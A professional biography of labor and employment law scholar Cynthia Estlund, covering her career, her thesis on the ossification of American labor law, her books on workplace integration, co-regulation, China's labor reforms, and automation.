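# Cynthia Estlund: a professional biography of the labor and employment law scholar

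## Education, union-side practice and early scholarship, 1978 to 2006

Cynthia Estlund (born 1957) is an American legal scholar who writes about union law, the rights of individual employees, and how firms govern their workers. She has taught at New York University School of Law since 2006. Her four books cover how the workplace brings together people from different backgrounds, firms that regulate themselves, China's labor reforms, and, in *Automation Anxiety* (2021), the prospect that machines will take over much of today's paid work.

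Estlund explained her interest in automation in a 2017 post on the labor law blog OnLabor. Firms had for years been shedding employees by contracting work out, but she thought their replacement of people with technology was the larger threat to economic and social life. She also suspected that labor and employment law contributed to the problem, because the costs it adds to hiring give firms a motive both to contract out and to automate. Labor law scholars had paid little attention to this, and she wanted that to change.

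### Training and posts

Estlund earned a degree in government from Lawrence University in Appleton, Wisconsin, in 1978, then went to Sweden on a Watson fellowship to study government programs for working parents. She stayed two years, learned Swedish, studied sociology and worked in the movement against nuclear power. In a 2006 NYU Law profile, *Introducing Cynthia Estlund*, she recalled admiring how unions in Sweden and much of Europe had helped to build "a humane society." From the time she entered Yale Law School, she was mainly interested in labor and employment law. She liked the idea of representing clients who had their own goals and some power to pursue them but needed a lawyer.

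After earning her J.D. in 1983, she clerked for Judge Patricia Wald of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. She then spent six months in Argentina, where she worked on the new democratic government's effort to prosecute the military for human rights abuses. She next practiced law, first at a small firm in Philadelphia and then at Bredhoff & Kaiser, a Washington firm that represents unions.

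In 1989 she moved to the University of Texas School of Law, where she taught property as well as labor and employment law, and she soon drew on both subjects in her writing. According to Justia's *Cynthia L. Estlund*, she became a full professor at Texas in 1993, served as associate dean there from 1995 to 1998, visited Columbia Law School in 1998, took a permanent post at Columbia in 1999, and was its vice dean for research in 2004–05. She was visiting NYU in early 2006 when Leiter reported, in *Estlund from Columbia to NYU*, that she had accepted its offer. She joined the faculty that fall.

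Estlund is now the Crystal Eastman Professor of Law at NYU. She was for many years the Catherine A. Rein Professor of Law, the title printed with her name in the *University of Chicago Law Review*'s Volume 90.2 (March 2023). The date of the change is undocumented. The Federalist Society's *Cynthia Estlund* page has the new title in its heading and the old one in its text, and many pages still have only the old one. Crystal Eastman (1881–1928) worked on issues close to Estlund's scholarship on workplace rights and employee speech. A lawyer and NYU law graduate, she investigated industrial accidents in Pittsburgh, helped draft New York's first workers' compensation law and co-founded the organization that became the American Civil Liberties Union.

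### Two bodies of law and one default rule

American lawyers divide workplace law into two fields. Labor law covers workers' collective action through unions, strikes and bargaining. Employment law covers workers' individual rights, such as a minimum wage, a safe workplace and protection from discrimination.

Estlund (2013) pointed out in *Labor Law Reform Again?* that labor law and employment law have fared very differently. Over half a century, Congress passed scores of statutes that created individual rights or raised minimum standards, but it let labor law stagnate. Private-sector union membership meanwhile fell from a peak of about 35 percent in the 1950s to 6.6 percent in 2012. She argued that this decline weakened employment law too, because unions had been the only formal means by which workers could help enforce their rights from inside a firm.

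Labor law rests on the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935. Under it, most private-sector employees may form unions, bargain collectively and, with or without a union, act together to improve their pay and conditions. An employer must recognize a union that has majority support and bargain with it in good faith. A five-member National Labor Relations Board decides disputes. Block, Nanda and Nayak explain in *The NLRA Under Attack* that only the Board's general counsel can prosecute a violation. A worker fired for organizing therefore cannot sue under the Act.

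Employment at will is the default rule in both fields. An employer may dismiss someone hired for an indefinite term for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. Legislatures and courts have made many exceptions, mostly for particular bad reasons such as race or retaliation, but only Montana has replaced the rule. So a worker who thinks her employer fired her for speaking up usually has to prove the motive, which is hard when the employer needs no reason.

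### Speech, access and mistaken beliefs

Estlund's first articles were about employee speech. In 1990 she warned against the courts' test that gives public employees First Amendment protection only when they speak on "matters of public concern." In 1992 she turned to employee expression under the NLRA, which protects some speech in private firms, where the Constitution does not bind the employer. By 1995 she had linked speech to job security, gathering evidence that many employees expect to lose their jobs for any kind of defiance, a belief that makes a right to speak of little use to them.

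Employers own the workplace and its parking lot, so they can often keep union organizers out. The National Labor Relations Board had ruled that organizers could hand out leaflets in a store's parking lot that was open to the public. In *Lechmere v. NLRB* (1992), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, relying on its 1956 decision that organizers may enter an employer's property only when they have no other reasonable way to reach the employees. Estlund responded in a 1994 article, "Labor, Property, and Sovereignty after *Lechmere*." She objected that workers in 1956 tended to live near the plant and each other, but by the 1980s they drove long distances from scattered homes and had few places to gather. Ways of contacting them that were once reasonable, she argued, no longer were.

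She also denied that property law had ever given owners an unlimited right to keep people out. Estlund returned to the point with older examples in a 2023 article, *Is Labor Law Internal or External to Private Law?* Innkeepers had a common law duty to serve all comers, and in 1971 New Jersey's highest court held that a farm owner could not bar people who brought legal and medical help to migrant workers living on the farm. She conceded that such cases are unusual and that rights of entry have mostly come from legislatures.

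Estlund's third early subject was the mistaken belief, which most American workers seem to hold, that the law protects them from being fired without good cause. *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (Estlund, 2002) started from surveys by the legal scholar Pauline Kim. About 90 percent of Kim's respondents thought it unlawful to fire someone out of personal dislike, and over 80 percent thought the same of firing someone to hire a cheaper replacement. Both are generally legal under employment at will. Kim then showed respondents a personnel manual in which the company reserved the right to dismiss anyone at any time, with or without cause. Three-quarters of those who had called the cost-saving dismissal illegal still thought so.

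Workers who think they already have job security don't bargain for it. This weakens the usual defense of the at-will rule, which is that workers who want job security can bargain for it or ask for higher pay to go without. Employers, in Estlund's phrase, get to "have it both ways" because they benefit from the morale of workers who feel secure while keeping the freedom to fire them.

Kim thought employees were mistaken about the law because they confused it with what is fair. Estlund added that employers encourage the confusion. Employers overestimate the danger of lawsuits, and one RAND study found that they set the size of their workforces as if wrongful-discharge suits cost a hundred times what they did, though Estlund noted that a reanalysis found much smaller effects. Because they fear lawsuits, employers set up internal grievance hearings at which a manager has to justify a dismissal,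 yet state in the handbook that no justification is needed. Employees conclude from the hearings that a dismissal must be justified, and ignore the handbook. Estlund admitted that she had no data for this part of the explanation, though it is plausible.

Estlund's remedy took account of Kim's result. A legal presumption that dismissal requires cause would do little good on its own, because an employer could defeat it with a one-sentence disclaimer, which employees would disregard as they do now. She proposed instead a legal right to be dismissed only for cause, which employees could waive only under a standard strict enough to ensure that they knew what they were giving up. An employer would then have to either tell employees clearly that they could be dismissed without cause or accept the obligation to have cause. The proposal's weakness, which Estlund acknowledged, is that an employee who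 understands the waiver perfectly may still have no real choice about signing it.

### "The Ossification of American Labor Law"

In the same year Estlund published her most influential article on unions, "The Ossification of American Labor Law," in the *Columbia Law Review*. She restated its argument more briefly in *The Ossification of American Labor Law and the Decline of Self-governance* (Estlund, 2007). She observed that hardly anyone in the United States openly disputes the right to organize and bargain, yet by 2007 unions represented only about eight percent of private-sector workers. Other scholars blamed employers' resistance, global competition, or unions that had stopped recruiting. Estlund added that labor law had lost the capacity to change, because nearly all the ways other fields of law renew themselves were blocked.

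Congress last revised the NLRA in 1959, and then only modestly. A bill to speed up union elections and deter employer misconduct had majority support in the late 1970s but died in the Senate after a five-week filibuster and six failed attempts to end debate. In the 1990s, bills to stop employers from permanently replacing strikers failed in a similar way. Unions blocked some changes too. When Congress voted to let employers sponsor employee committees, President Clinton vetoed the bill. Estlund thought the standoff heavily favored employers, because they can do without unions, while unions shrink as the standoff continues.

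The 1935 Act prevents firms from experimenting on their own, because it forbids an employer to support any employee organization that deals with it over working conditions. Congress meant to ban sham "company unions," but the ban also covers the joint committees of workers and managers that nearly 60 percent of employees preferred in a survey by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers. Estlund did not take that preference entirely at face value, since workers may have chosen what they thought their employers would tolerate.

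Much of employment law's growth has come from lawsuits. Plaintiffs' lawyers bring new theories to court in the hope of damages and fees, judges accept some of them, and a few large verdicts are enough to make employers careful. Labor law lacks this source of growth because workers cannot sue to enforce the NLRA's basic rights. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages, so a determined employer can treat firing an organizer as a minor business expense. The drafters avoided private lawsuits because unions in 1935 regarded the courts as enemies.

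Estlund compared the National Labor Relations Board, which had been given the job of keeping the law current, to a car edging through the narrow cobbled streets of an old European town. On one side is the text of an old statute, and on the other are Supreme Court precedents that only Congress can undo and appeals courts that are quick to overrule the Board when it tries something new. *Lechmere* was one of her examples.

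States and cities often try out reforms before Congress does, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the NLRA preempts almost any labor law reform they might attempt. A state may not even add a penalty for conduct that the NLRA already prohibits, or refuse contracts to firms that violate it.

Neither the Constitution nor international law has forced change from above, though either might have. Since the late 1940s, the Supreme Court has treated union picketing largely as economic activity for Congress to regulate, even though it protected nearly identical picketing and boycotts by civil rights activists. International human rights standards carry little weight in American courts on any subject, including labor.

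Estlund argued that unchanging labor law hurts unions more than employers because every new American workplace opens without a union, and employees must act to get one, normally against the employer's opposition. As old firms close and new ones replace them, unions need an effective law so they can keep organizing and avoid shrinking, while employers have no such need.

The argument is stronger on why labor law failed to adapt than on how much harm that failure did. Estlund acknowledged that nobody can know what a less paralyzed Congress would have enacted, or which side would have gained more had states been free to experiment. Economic change did a good deal of the damage on its own. Estlund (2020), in *Yesterday's Labor Law and Today's Challenges*, described how mobile capital, global competition and long supply chains had given firms more ways and more reasons to escape unions.

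The strongest challenge to the thesis came from the Board's own actions under President Biden. In *Labor Law Breaks Free*, Reddy (2024) called Estlund's article "field-defining" but argued that the Biden Board had partly reversed ossification without a new statute. In Reddy's view, the Board had always had the authority but had lacked the political will. This fairly corrects the picture of a Board with almost no room to act, but the gains were vulnerable. In 2025 President Trump fired a Board member, Gwynne Wilcox, before her term ended, and the Supreme Court let the removal stand while she challenged it. This left the Board without the quorum it needs to issue decisions. Meanwhile, SpaceX, Amazon and other employers were asking courts to declare the Board's structure unconstitutional.

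The other routes to change had not opened much either. Congress had still passed no major revision by 2025. Constitutional law had come to play a larger role, but in employers' favor. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farm owners' property when it let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day during limited periods of the year. Estlund thought the decision seriously wrong. Change is most likely to come from the states, and the attack on the Board may make it possible. Block and colleagues reported that lawmakers in California, Massachusetts and New York were considering laws that would take effect if the federal system stopped working, on the theory that a statute no one can enforce should no longer displace state law. The blockage Estlund described has mostly held, and if it ends, the reason may be that the federal system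 collapsed rather than that it was repaired.

Estlund told NYU Law that her 2002 article was "a bit of a eulogy," and the profile called it her last traditional piece on labor law. She still thought the basic rights to organize and bargain were indispensable, but she had given up, for the foreseeable future, on improving the workplace from within labor law. She concluded that new proposals would have to start elsewhere and avoid relying on it. Her 2003 book on the ties that form between coworkers of different races and her 2005 article on firms that police their own compliance already took this approach.

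## Working Together and Regoverning the Workplace, 2000 to 2010

Estlund's first book, *Working Together* (2003), grew out of her writing on employee speech. In a 1997 article on harassment, she sketched the workplace as a place where people of different races get to know each other. She developed the idea in a 1998 essay, *The Workplace in a Racially Diverse Society*, then in a 2000 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and finally in the book.

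### The argument of *Working Together*

President Clinton had called for a "national conversation about race," and Estlund asked where it would take place. Most Americans lived, worshipped and sent their children to school mainly among people of their own race. Even in mixed neighborhoods, people socialized little across racial lines. In a 1992 survey of the Detroit area, 89 percent of black residents and 70 percent of white residents had at least one family of the other race in their neighborhood, but only 8 percent and 5 percent, respectively, had ever visited such a neighbor's home. The army and the universities had integrated further, but most people spend at most a few years in either. Work lasts for decades and brings adults together daily on tasks that require some trust.

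The workplace also makes it hard for people of different races to avoid each other. A homeowner who dislikes the new neighbors can move, but an employee who dislikes a new coworker usually needs the paycheck. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids the employer to keep the newcomer out because of race. Estlund (2003), in *Working Together*, argued that this lack of choice is a large part of why integration has gone comparatively well at work. She later called it "compelled association" in NYU Law's *Retooled Economies*, a 2021 interview. People who have to finish a job together talk, gossip and sometimes become friends, and they take those ties home with them. In her view, this does some good even if they never discuss race.

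Since Tocqueville, most theorists of civil society have held that citizens learn to trust and cooperate in voluntary associations, such as churches, clubs and parent-teacher groups. They usually left out the workplace because it belongs to the market and people are not free there. By the time Estlund wrote, many of them worried that Americans had stopped joining associations, including bowling leagues. Estlund answered, "We may be bowling alone, but we are working together," a line that Grant Hayden (2005) singled out in a review of *Working Together*.

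She objected that people who are free to choose their associates tend to choose people like themselves, and the Constitution often protects that choice. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that the government has much less say over whom people marry than over whom they work with. It also gave special protection to groups formed to promote shared beliefs. The law can therefore integrate workplaces in ways that it cannot integrate religious congregations.

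If society as a whole gains from mixed workplaces, the law has a reason to promote them beyond fairness to each applicant. This changed the case for affirmative action, whose defenders usually argued that it made up for past discrimination or that a diverse staff did better work. Hayden noted that Estlund valued diversity for the connections it forced people to make, though she thought it would usually not raise productivity and might cause some friction. She also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, to concentrate on hiring. Most discrimination happened there, but most lawsuits were about firing because rejected applicants seldom know why an employer turned them down. She thought courts should look less at an employer's motives and more at whom it hired. She saw protections for speech and fair procedure at work as individual rights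 that also helped coworkers deal with each other constructively.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence that people of different races mix at work is fairly good. In one survey that Hayden cited from the book, about two-thirds of white respondents worked directly with at least one black coworker. In the Detroit study, conversations on the job were by far the most common form of contact between black and white residents. Estlund also relied on a 1986 study by Mary Jackman and Marie Crane, who found that white people with many black coworkers were twelve times as likely to have a black friend as those with few. Having many black neighbors multiplied the odds by only six.

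These are correlations, and white people who are already comfortable with black people may be more willing to take jobs in mixed workplaces. But the same is true of neighborhoods, probably more so, since people pay more attention to race when choosing a home than a job. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain why the figure is higher for work.

It is harder to show that contact at work changes attitudes. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when it is sustained, personal and cooperative, when those in charge approve of it, and when the people involved have equal status. Estlund thought many jobs came close to meeting these conditions. Her main evidence on attitudes was a study by Lee Sigelman and Susan Welch, who found that black people with white friends perceived less racial hostility, as did white people who had contact with black neighbors.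 Among whites, interracial friendship and contact with black neighbors were both associated with a stronger desire for integration, though some of the effects were modest.

But Sigelman and Welch's results, as Estlund quoted them, concerned friends and neighbors. They support her argument only indirectly, in that work produces friendships and friendships go with better racial attitudes. Desegregated schools fit her argument less well, because children there, like workers, cannot easily walk away, yet studies of their racial attitudes had mixed results. Estlund acknowledged this, along with the criticism that contact theory neglects power and real conflicts of interest, and claimed only that contact was part of the answer.

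Workplaces fail the condition of equal status more often than any other. In the mid-1990s, black workers were 10.7 percent of the American workforce, but 33.2 percent of nurses' aides and orderlies and only 7.4 percent of managers and professionals, up from 5.6 percent in 1983. Estlund concluded that integrating the upper ranks was especially important. She had less to offer on class, and Hayden reported that she admitted the workplace mostly reinforces class divisions.

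It also seems odd to look for democratic habits in a place where the boss gives the orders and can usually fire people without a good reason. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson later raised a broader version of this objection in *Private Government*. OnLabor's *Estlund on Elizabeth Anderson's Private Government* quotes Estlund's own statement of the problem, that a free society tolerates "private outposts of autocratic rule and unfreedom." In the LPE Project's *Workplace Autocracy in an Era of Fissuring*, Estlund called Anderson "entirely on the mark" about employers' control over their workers.

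Estlund replied in *Working Together* that a workplace does not have to be democratic to help democracy, and that the limits on freedom there may even make integration easier. This argument works well for ties between races, since people can become friends under a bad boss, but less well for civic skills such as persuasion, compromise and group decision-making, which people learn by practicing them. Few American employees have any part in workplace decisions, and Estlund (2009) herself said in *Corporate Self-Regulation and the Future of Workplace Governance*, a lecture that outlined her next book, that people practice these skills more where employees have some part.

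The argument also depends on coworkers spending a long time in the same place. In 1998 Estlund already worried that temporary work and information technology would weaken ties between coworkers, and the 2003 book discussed telecommuting, high turnover and low-wage jobs in which workers hardly get to talk. The pandemic made this concern more pressing. She told NYU Law in 2021 that the rise of remote work had set off "alarm bells," because working together does the most good in long-term, face-to-face relationships. Colleagues still have to cooperate on video calls, but they probably have less opportunity for the small talk that turns them into friends.

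### Rights without representation

In 2004 Wal-Mart was fighting wage claims and a sex discrimination class action with 1.6 million members. It announced a "Corporate Compliance Team," software to make sure workers took their breaks, and a plan to tie managers' pay partly to diversity goals. In *Reconstituting the Law of the Workplace in an Era of Self-Regulation*, Estlund (2004) asked how to interpret these measures. The paper was a draft of her 2005 *Columbia Law Review* article, which she expanded into *Regoverning the Workplace* (2010).

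She began her answer by contrasting the decline of unions with the growth of individual rights. Congress had passed laws on discrimination (1964), workplace safety (1970), pensions (1974), plant closings (1988) and family leave (1993), but none gave workers much say in running the workplace.

Fear of lawsuits led employers to adopt harassment policies, diversity programs and internal grievance hearings, and many required employees to take legal claims to private arbitration. The law then began to reward employers for policing themselves. In 1998 and 1999, the Supreme Court held that an employer with reasonable policies and complaint procedures could avoid liability for some harassment and could avoid punitive damages for discrimination. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had exempted firms with approved safety programs from routine inspections since 1982. Federal sentencing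 guidelines reduced penalties for companies that had an effective compliance program when they broke the law.

Such rewards make sense because a firm that faces the same penalty however hard it tries to obey the law may prefer not to look for violations, since an internal report can become evidence against it. Giving credit for self-policing removes that motive. But a court or agency that cannot tell a working complaint procedure from a fake one will reward both. Estlund called the result "cosmetic compliance," a term she borrowed from the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec. Her examples in the 2009 lecture included Tyson Foods, which promised its workers a safe workplace in a "Bill of Rights" while they suffered high rates of injury on its poultry lines. Another was Wal-Mart, by then the most sued employer in the country, although it was also the largest private employer and would have faced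 many lawsuits anyway.

Estlund thought workplace law was especially easy to evade in this way. Employees know the most about violations such as unpaid overtime, but they can lose their jobs for reporting them, whereas a customer injured by a dangerous product can sue without that risk. And since a safer or better-paid workplace benefits everyone there, each employee has a reason to let somebody else complain.

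### What co-regulation requires

In *Regoverning the Workplace*, Estlund argued that self-regulation was here to stay and that reformers should try to steer it. In the lecture, she stated her condition as "no employer self-regulation without employee representation." She took the basic idea from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which gives the government, the firm and the workers' representatives each a role in enforcement. She called her version "monitored self-regulation" in the 2004 draft and "co-regulation" in the book.

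An employer that joins the system agrees to a code of conduct, which covers its legal duties and sometimes more, and lets outside monitors inspect its records and talk to its workers in confidence. In return, the government withholds some penalties and the courts limit punitive damages, though workers can still sue. The monitors have to distinguish honest mistakes from cheating, and a firm that cheats loses its protection. The system depends on the state continuing to pursue the worst offenders outside it, since employers would otherwise have little reason to join.

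A union speaks for the workers where there is one, but Estlund considered employee committees too weak to fill that role on their own in nonunion workplaces. Some evidence suggested that the committees improved safety. But their members could be fired like any other employee, and the committees did not seem to challenge hazards that were expensive to fix, such as a poultry line that runs too fast. She therefore wanted unions or worker centers, which are community groups that help mostly immigrant workers, to choose the monitors and hold them accountable. She wanted employers to have no part in the choice. Some accounting firms had inspected overseas factories for companies that were also their consulting clients, and they had warned the factory owners in advance and interviewed workers in front of supervisors.

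Estlund proposed a "representation remedy" for employers who kept breaking wage laws. A government agency would supervise an election of worker representatives at the firm and protect them from retaliation. Low-wage employers try hard to avoid dealing with organized workers, so she expected the threat of such an election to deter some violations as well. She conceded that the elected bodies could become shams, or even be used against unions.

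Small firms were a problem for the whole scheme, because they had the worst conditions and usually no compliance program to build on. One way to reach them was through their customers. The Department of Labor can block shipments of goods made for illegally low pay, and it used that threat to get clothing manufacturers to monitor their contractors. Studies found that the contractors complied better afterward, though far from fully. Estlund counted this in favor of monitoring, but she objected that workers had no role and that no clear rules kept the monitors independent.

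### The greengrocers' code

The program closest to her model covered New York City's greengrocers, small shops that sell produce and basic groceries. The law professor Matthew Bodie wrote in *The Potential for State Labor Law* that the city had about 2,000 of them, many with Korean owners and mostly Mexican workers. In 1999 a union and a neighborhood coalition began sending workers to the state attorney general's Labor Bureau. The workers earned $180 to $360 for a 72-hour week, when the legal minimum, including overtime, was $453.20.

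The bureau settled with between ten and twenty stores, which each paid $30,000 to $105,000 in back wages. These were large sums for a family shop, but the bureau had only eight lawyers and could not cover the whole industry store by store. So it negotiated a code of conduct with a Korean-American association, the state labor federation and Casa Mexico, an advocacy group for Mexican workers. They announced the code in September 2002.

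By signing, a store agreed to obey the wage laws and to give workers a week of paid vacation and two or three paid sick days after their first year or two. It also accepted surprise visits from a monitor, who could question workers privately for up to fifteen minutes. The attorney general promised not to investigate its past wage violations. If the monitor found a problem, he was to return three weeks later, and a store that had not fixed it would lose the amnesty.

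About 200 stores had signed by August 2003, roughly a tenth of the industry. For *The Story Behind the New York City Greengrocer Code of Conduct*, Bodie (2004) interviewed Patricia Smith, who ran the bureau. She said the monitors were finding stores in compliance with minimum wage and overtime rules, and no store had dropped out. A year later she told Estlund that nearly every store inspected was in substantial compliance. If so, many workers' pay had risen a great deal.

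But Smith was in charge of the program, so she is not a neutral judge of it, and her own account gives a reason for doubt. The most common violation was that stores kept no record of when people started and stopped work. She told Bodie that the monitors could see that a worker had been paid for ten hours, but not whether he had worked longer. That makes overtime violations hard to rule out. She also expected the code to matter less over time, because the amnesty would be worth nothing once the six-year limit on claims for the old violations ran out.

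The workers' part in the code was small. Employers agreed to negotiate only if the unions organizing greengrocers stayed away, and no greengrocery workers took part. The attorney general chose the monitor, who reported to that office. A three-member committee with a seat for Casa Mexico was supposed to oversee the code, but in August 2003 the Korean side had not filled its seat and the committee had had no cases. Larger stores were to have an employee contact person, whom the monitor would pick after talking to the staff. Estlund called this mostly symbolic, since few stores had as many as ten workers. The code is decent evidence that a credible threat combined with inspections can raise wages, but it offers little evidence of what worker representation adds, because there was hardly any.

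### Can workers have a voice without a union?

The most serious doubt about co-regulation was that, as the legal scholar Adelle Blackett had warned, corporate self-regulation might end up "supplanting rather than buttressing democratic participation in the workplace." Some of the evidence Estlund cited supports this concern. About a dozen states required workplace safety committees, and the economist David Weil found that unionized employers were more likely to set them up and that their committees did more to improve enforcement. OSHA's program for firms with good safety records called for employee "involvement," but a non-union firm could satisfy this by having individual workers join an inspection or a suggestion program.

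Estlund largely agreed that a good union would do the job better, because it has money, expertise and a base outside the firm, but she answered that most workers were not going to get one. Even if Congress passed the union-backed reform bill then under discussion, she expected unions to reach no more than 15 percent of private-sector workers. "I am still a fan of unions and collective bargaining," she told NYU Law (2010) when the book came out, but workers also needed other ways to take part.

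Estlund hoped that workers who were strong enough to claim their legal rights might become strong enough to ask for more, including a say in how the firm was run. This is possible, but employers can foresee it too and may resist. The greengrocers let monitors into their shops to read the payroll and question the staff in private, but still fought hard against letting their workers have their own representatives.

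## China's labor reforms and the turn to automation, 2011 to 2018

Estlund had asked how American employees could have a voice at work without a union. In China, the question applied to the whole workforce, because the Communist Party permits only one union and controls it. She began studying the country in 2009. According to NYU Law's *The Chinese Labor Problem*, she made more than a dozen trips there and talked with scholars, union and government officials, and Party intellectuals. This research led to her third book, *A New Deal for China's Workers?* (2017).

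### A New Deal without independent unions

The book's title compares how the American and Chinese governments responded to strikes. In the 1930s, labor unrest in the United States helped bring about minimum wage laws and the NLRA, which protected independent unions. China's leaders also faced rising strikes and wanted the prosperity and stability that followed the New Deal, but they considered independent unions a threat to one-party rule. In an essay summarizing the book for China-US Focus, *Opening and Closing Valves of Labor Pressure in China* (2017), Estlund argued that fear of an independent labor movement shaped Chinese policy at least as much as the real movement had shaped the New Deal. Because of that fear, the government raised minimum wages and made labor rights easier to enforce, but it also detained organizers.

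The official union, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, did little to prevent strikes. Employers largely fund it and managers often lead its factory chapters, both of which would be illegal in the United States. Workers don't trust it, so it can't control when they strike or for how long. Officials handled strikes one at a time, often by pressing the employer to make concessions. They rarely arrested ordinary strikers, since arrests could turn a pay dispute into a political one. But in 2015 they detained activists who had appeared at several strikes, even though the activists had been trying to steer strikers toward bargaining.

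After a wave of strikes at Honda plants in 2010, reformers proposed letting workers elect the leaders of their union chapters. Elected leaders might keep workers loyal to the official union but might also bring independent activism into it. Estlund (2014), in *NYU JILP Symposium*, called the move toward elections "cautious, spotty, and weak," and by 2017 she thought it had stalled. The government also extended workers' congresses, a form of employee representation from the planned economy, to private companies. She thought the congresses only superficially resembled German works councils, through which employees negotiate with management.

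Estlund left open whether China could achieve labor peace this way. She noted that its leaders could look at the United States, where unions and strikes had dwindled, and hope to reach the same point without ever allowing independent unions. She expected wages to keep rising if the economy held up, but she thought workers who wanted to "speak and act for themselves" faced a long and difficult struggle.

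The China scholar and journalist Jonathan Mirsky (2017), reviewing *A New Deal for China's Workers?* in *Times Higher Education*, found the book hard to follow because Estlund "appears unable to make up her mind." She admired how much China's leaders got done, then described their crackdown on dissent on the same page. This criticism is a little unfair, since she argued that reform and repression had the same motive. Mirsky's more serious complaint is that Estlund did not interview ordinary workers. The book is therefore probably a better guide to what officials feared than to what workers wanted.

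Later events mostly support her. According to *Leninists in a Chinese Factory*, workers at Jasic, a Shenzhen manufacturer, took their grievances to the district office of the official union in May 2018, then tried to set up a chapter at their plant. Although the Party already controlled that union, the company fired the leaders, and police arrested workers and the students and activists who came to support them. In early 2019, police arrested more activists from the groups that had taught strikers to bargain, and little of that movement survived. Estlund may have overestimated how skillfully the government could combine concessions with force. The political scientist Manfred Elfstrom, interviewed in The China Project's *Labor unrest and how China balances repression and responsiveness*, said that the two tend to interfere with each other over time.

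### From Foxconn to robots

Real wages in China rose about tenfold between 1990 and 2015. Some manufacturers moved to poorer countries, and others bought machines. By 2016 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had replaced 60,000 of its workers in China with robots. In *What Should We Do After Work?*, Estlund (2018) opened with Foxconn and argued that automation might threaten American jobs more than Chinese factories or Uber did.

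Andy Stern, a former union president, had recently predicted in *Raising the Floor* that there would be much less work in the future, and he called for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Estlund credited the book with helping to start a debate over basic income, but she thought labor law scholars were still neglecting the underlying problem of jobs lost to technology. She posted a draft of her own article in September 2017 and summarized it in three posts on OnLabor before the *Yale Law Journal* published it the next year.

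Estlund had argued in *Working Together* that the workplace is where Americans of different backgrounds learn to get along. If so, people who lose their jobs lose more than pay. She told NYU Law that this was part of her own anxiety about automation and made her skeptical of replacing work with a guaranteed income. She acknowledged in the article that professors with interesting jobs may idealize work.

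### Why this wave might be different

Most economists expected automation to continue as it had for two centuries, destroying some jobs while creating others that were usually better. Estlund doubted this because machines were taking on a much wider range of human abilities. In July 2016 President Obama's chief economist named translation as something computers could not do nearly as well as people. Four months later Google released a version of its translation software that came much closer to human quality.

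She relied mainly on the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, for the size of the threat. It estimated that existing technology could take over activities that fill 46 percent of Americans' paid working time. The share was 73 percent in hotels and restaurants but only 36 percent in health care and social assistance. The institute thought the change could take two to six decades, because firms have to reorganize jobs around the machines and a machine has to cost less than the people it replaces. It rated the use of expertise in planning and creative work among the hardest things to automate, estimating that machines could take over 18 percent of the time spent on it. That figure now looks too low, since language models do a good deal of such work.

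Nobody had comparably detailed estimates of new jobs. In her 2017 post, Estlund complained that McKinsey had simply assumed displaced workers would find other work. That December, McKinsey published a forecast in which new jobs roughly kept pace with lost ones, provided that the country spent heavily on training, infrastructure and income support, and that automation moved at a moderate speed. Estlund still had doubts, because the forecast depended on consumers having more money to spend, and the gains might go mostly to rich people, who spend a smaller share of their income. Machines might also make whatever new things people wanted to buy.

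The evidence at the time was mostly against her. Unemployment was near a historic low, and productivity was growing slowly, though it should have been rising fast if machines were rapidly replacing people. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute blamed stagnant wages on globalization, weak unions and poor enforcement of labor standards. Estlund did not claim to settle the dispute. She looked for policies that would be worth having even if the job losses never came, and that would slow the losses if they did, giving workers and governments more time to adjust.

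### Two ways to avoid having employees

The economist David Weil used the term "fissuring" to describe how large firms get work done through contractors, suppliers, franchises and freelancers instead of their own employees. Estlund argued that fissuring and automation have the same causes. New technology makes both easier, and competition for customers and investors pushes firms to cut costs. Fissuring and automation also let firms avoid the expense and trouble of employing people. She quoted the investment banker Steven Berkenfeld, who said that chief executives ask first whether they can automate a job, then whether they can outsource it, then whether an independent contractor could do it, and that "hiring an employee is the last resort."

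This is one banker's impression, but the costs are real. Payroll taxes and similar charges can add 18 to 26 percent to a salary. Employees can also sue the firm, or do something that leads someone else to sue it. In *Regoverning the Workplace*, Estlund had hoped to make corporate compliance departments work to employees' advantage. She now counted those departments among the costs of employing people, at billions of dollars a year for large firms.

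Automation removes these costs more completely than contracting out does. Apple did not employ the people who assembled its phones, but it still faced a scandal when a dozen Foxconn workers killed themselves in 2010. Robots don't get hurt, strike or ask for raises, and they tend to become cheaper and more capable every year.

Most labor scholars wanted to answer fissuring by making large firms legally responsible for more of the people who work for them, which Estlund called shoring up the "fortress of employment." In *Automation and Job Loss*, the second OnLabor post, she explained the drawback. If the law treats Uber as its drivers' employer, the drivers gain rights, but Uber has a somewhat stronger reason to switch to self-driving cars. Requiring employers to provide more benefits or greatly increasing the minimum wage has the same effect, though she accepted that small minimum wage increases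 do little harm to employment. She still thought large firms should answer for abuses in their supply chains, but she wanted advocates to recognize the tradeoff.

### Who should pay

In *Automation and Work*, the last of the three posts, Estlund proposed deciding what workers are entitled to separately from who pays for it. In her view, an employer should pay when it causes a harm or is in the best position to prevent it. Otherwise, charging the employer only makes hiring more expensive, and the public should pay instead.

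| Right or benefit | Who would be responsible | Estlund's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe workplace | Employer | It controls many of the hazards, and paying for injuries gives it a reason to prevent them |
| Freedom from discrimination and retaliation | Employer | Liability deters misconduct |
| Limits on hours and fair schedules | Employer | It sets the schedule |
| Family leave | Employer holds the job open; the public pays some or all of the lost wages | Only the employer can give the job back, but it did not cause the need for leave |
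| Health insurance | Public | Employers generally don't cause workers' medical needs |
| A living wage | Employer pays a moderate minimum; the public tops it up | A very high minimum wage would cost jobs |

Estlund wanted the law to be stricter about employers evading their share of responsibility. She would extend some protections, such as those against discrimination, to independent contractors, and hold large firms liable for suppliers' violations that the firms knew or should have known about.

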